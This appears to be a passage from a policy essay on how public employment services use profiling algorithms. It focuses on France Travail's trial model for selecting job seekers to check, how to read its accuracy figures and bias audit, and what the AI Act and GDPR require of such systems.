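Public bodies have some serious reasons for secrecy. French law lets them withhold documents whose release would make offences harder to detect, and people who know how a system selects suspicious files can avoid its triggers. Some Polish clients gamed their questionnaire in a similar way. The argument for secrecy is weaker when scores are used to allocate support. A job seeker can't change her age or how long she was unemployed five years ago, and a client who exaggerates her difficulties to get a course is a smaller problem than one who hides undeclared work.

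The French family benefits fund, CNAF, shows how the secrecy argument can be used too broadly. Its much larger system calculates over 13 million suspicion scores a month, and low income and unemployment are among the factors that raise them, according to SAF's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), a lawyers' union statement on a challenge before France's highest administrative court. On 15 January 2026 the fund published its newest model, which it had just started using. Five days later it was still defending the secrecy of its current source code in that case, as the campaign group La Quadrature du Net (2026) pointed out to the court. If the fund could publish the new model, the risk of people gaming the system was probably smaller than it had claimed. The publication also shows that the group's page *Fight against algorithmic social control* exaggerates when it accuses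 administrations of refusing to provide any information.

A service may also refuse access to protect contractors' trade secrets or job seekers' privacy, but neither reason requires it to turn away all researchers. The IAB's data centre already lets outside researchers work with anonymised records, and a service could give them scores, cut-offs and caseworkers' decisions on the same terms. The researchers could publish error rates for each group without publishing the weights.

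The argument for outside access is that an auditor's choices can change the verdict. The Flemish model disadvantaged people of foreign origin when measured by false positives and favoured them when measured by false negatives. AMS published only one measure of error, precision. A service that audits itself can choose the measure that suits it, even without intending to mislead, while independent researchers can calculate all of them. Internal checks can also work, as in the French trial described below, but outsiders can judge them only if the service publishes the results.

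The AI Act will help regulators more than researchers. Market surveillance authorities can examine documentation and training data and, if necessary, source code. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documentation and, if it is not enough, ask for a test of the system. The public will see the register entry, with a summary of the assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Unlike the EU's rules for very large online platforms, the Act gives vetted researchers no right to data. A university team would still need the employment service's consent or a national law to repeat the German audit on a live system.

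### From support to checks

Employment services also check whether people who receive benefits are looking for work. In France, these checks rose from 200,000 in 2017 to 730,000 in 2025, according to Leclerc. *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour choisir les demandeurs d'emploi à contrôler* (Olcina, 2026) puts the 2025 figure at 944,000. The government's target for 2027 is 1.5 million.

On 20 July 2026 La Quadrature du Net and Radio France disclosed that France Travail was testing an algorithm to choose which job seekers to check. They relied on an internal document dated 10 December 2025 that staff had presented to the agency's AI ethics committee. The model is a decision tree that sorts people into "suspect" and "not suspect" using 26 variables, including education, time on the register, cancelled or postponed appointments, and whether the person has put a CV online. According to Jean-Baptiste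 A. (2026), in *France Travail teste une IA qui traque les chômeurs*, the agency trained it on about 60,000 past checks and tried it on 7,000 people who had left their last job by mutual agreement with their employer. The agency wanted to extend it to other groups and send inspectors a targeted list every month. Since people on minimum income support must now register too, the model could eventually score about six million people.

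France Travail built this model for checks rather than repurposing a support score, but the model uses records that job seekers created while asking for help. A lone mother who postpones two appointments because her child is ill may look less committed than someone with no children, although an adviser who knew the reason might have offered her help with childcare. A support score could create the same conflict between helping people and checking on them. The Polish ministry hoped that its profiles would also reveal who had little interest in a job. In the leaflet *IA et algorithme de profilage* (2024), the French union Solidaires complained that French algorithms gave people scores for suspicion or employability.

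The published results are difficult to judge. The algorithm identified 79% of the cases that led to an in-depth check and 64% of those that ended in a sanction or a renewed push to find work. These figures measure recall, not how many people were wrongly flagged. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people would end up with a sanction or a renewed push. The algorithm finds 128 of them whether it flags 300 people or 600, but it wrongly flags 172 people in the first case and 472 in the second. Jean-Baptiste A. also reports a "check rate" of 50.4% with the algorithm and 33.2% without it. If this is the share of selected files that merited an in-depth check, the algorithm's selections merited one about 1.5 times as often as the old method's. If it is the share of people who were checked, it shows only that the agency checked more of them.

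France Travail checked for bias and found that an early version selected people with the lowest incomes too often. The agency traced this to the daily wage used to calculate benefits and removed that variable, though other variables may still act as proxies for income. It also reduced a second bias, linked to education, but did not eliminate it. This is evidence that an internal audit can find real faults. The published figures do not break down the errors by gender or nationality.

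The training data are a further concern, because a model trained on targeted checks learns most about the people whom inspectors already suspected. La Quadrature du Net's *France Travail expérimente une IA générative de contrôle* (2026) explains that some of the agency's checks target particular groups, such as performing arts workers and cross-border commuters, while others are random. A withdrawn amendment of September 2023, published by the Assemblée nationale, argued that only random checks preserve statistical equality between job seekers. Random selection equalises the chance of a check, but it subjects many more people who have done nothing wrong to checks for each breach it finds. A service could keep targeting and also check a random sample every month to measure how often the algorithm wrongly flags people in each group.

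The second disclosure, on 23 October 2026, concerned generative AI. In a document of 30 June, France Travail described a system that would read a person's file during a check and give the inspector a summary with "points of attention". At first the system would not start checks or contact anyone. By 2030 the agency wants to automate the whole process, from choosing people to asking them for evidence. It also expects the time saved to help it carry out 1.5 million checks in 2027, 400,000 more than in 2026, without more staff. If staff hours stayed the same, the time available for each check would fall by 27%.

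France Travail told the news site Mediapart that the tools would improve support and that an adviser would still examine each case individually before any sanction, according to Bernard's *France Travail veut utiliser une IA pour surveiller les chômeurs* (2026). It had earlier defended the targeting algorithm as a way to choose files by objective criteria. The individual examination matters for Article 22 of the GDPR, but it matters less for a person whom the algorithm wrongly selects, because she has to prove that she is looking for work even if the adviser is careful. Advisers will also find it harder to examine cases individually if they have less time and start from a summary they didn't write. France's Court of Auditors had already warned in January of high risks to personal data, transparency and fairness in the agency's use of AI, according to 24matins' *France Travail et l’IA des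 contrôles, pourquoi le sujet crispe* (2026).

Under the AI Act, the targeting algorithm is probably high-risk because it helps to establish whether people still meet the conditions for a benefit that the agency can reduce or withdraw. France Travail could argue that the algorithm only prepares a human examination, but the exemption for preparatory tasks does not apply to systems that profile people. The Act's ban on social scoring, in force since February 2025, covers scores based on people's behaviour or characteristics that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated context. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a labour agency that decides on support using data with no apparent connection to that purpose, such as marital status or addiction. Missed appointments are related to job search, so the French trial probably falls outside the ban.

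The GDPR also limits the use of support scores for sanctions, because an authority may not process data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. Such use would be a large change for the job seeker, from an offer of help to a possible loss of income. But this limit is weak where one agency handles both support and sanctions under one statute. Germany's Social Code lets an authority reuse data it holds if it needs them for another task under the code, such as checking entitlement to benefits. The law authorising a German support score would therefore need to ban its use for sanctions explicitly. The bill on modernising employment promotion, which would let the agency test new technologies, is an obvious place for this ban.
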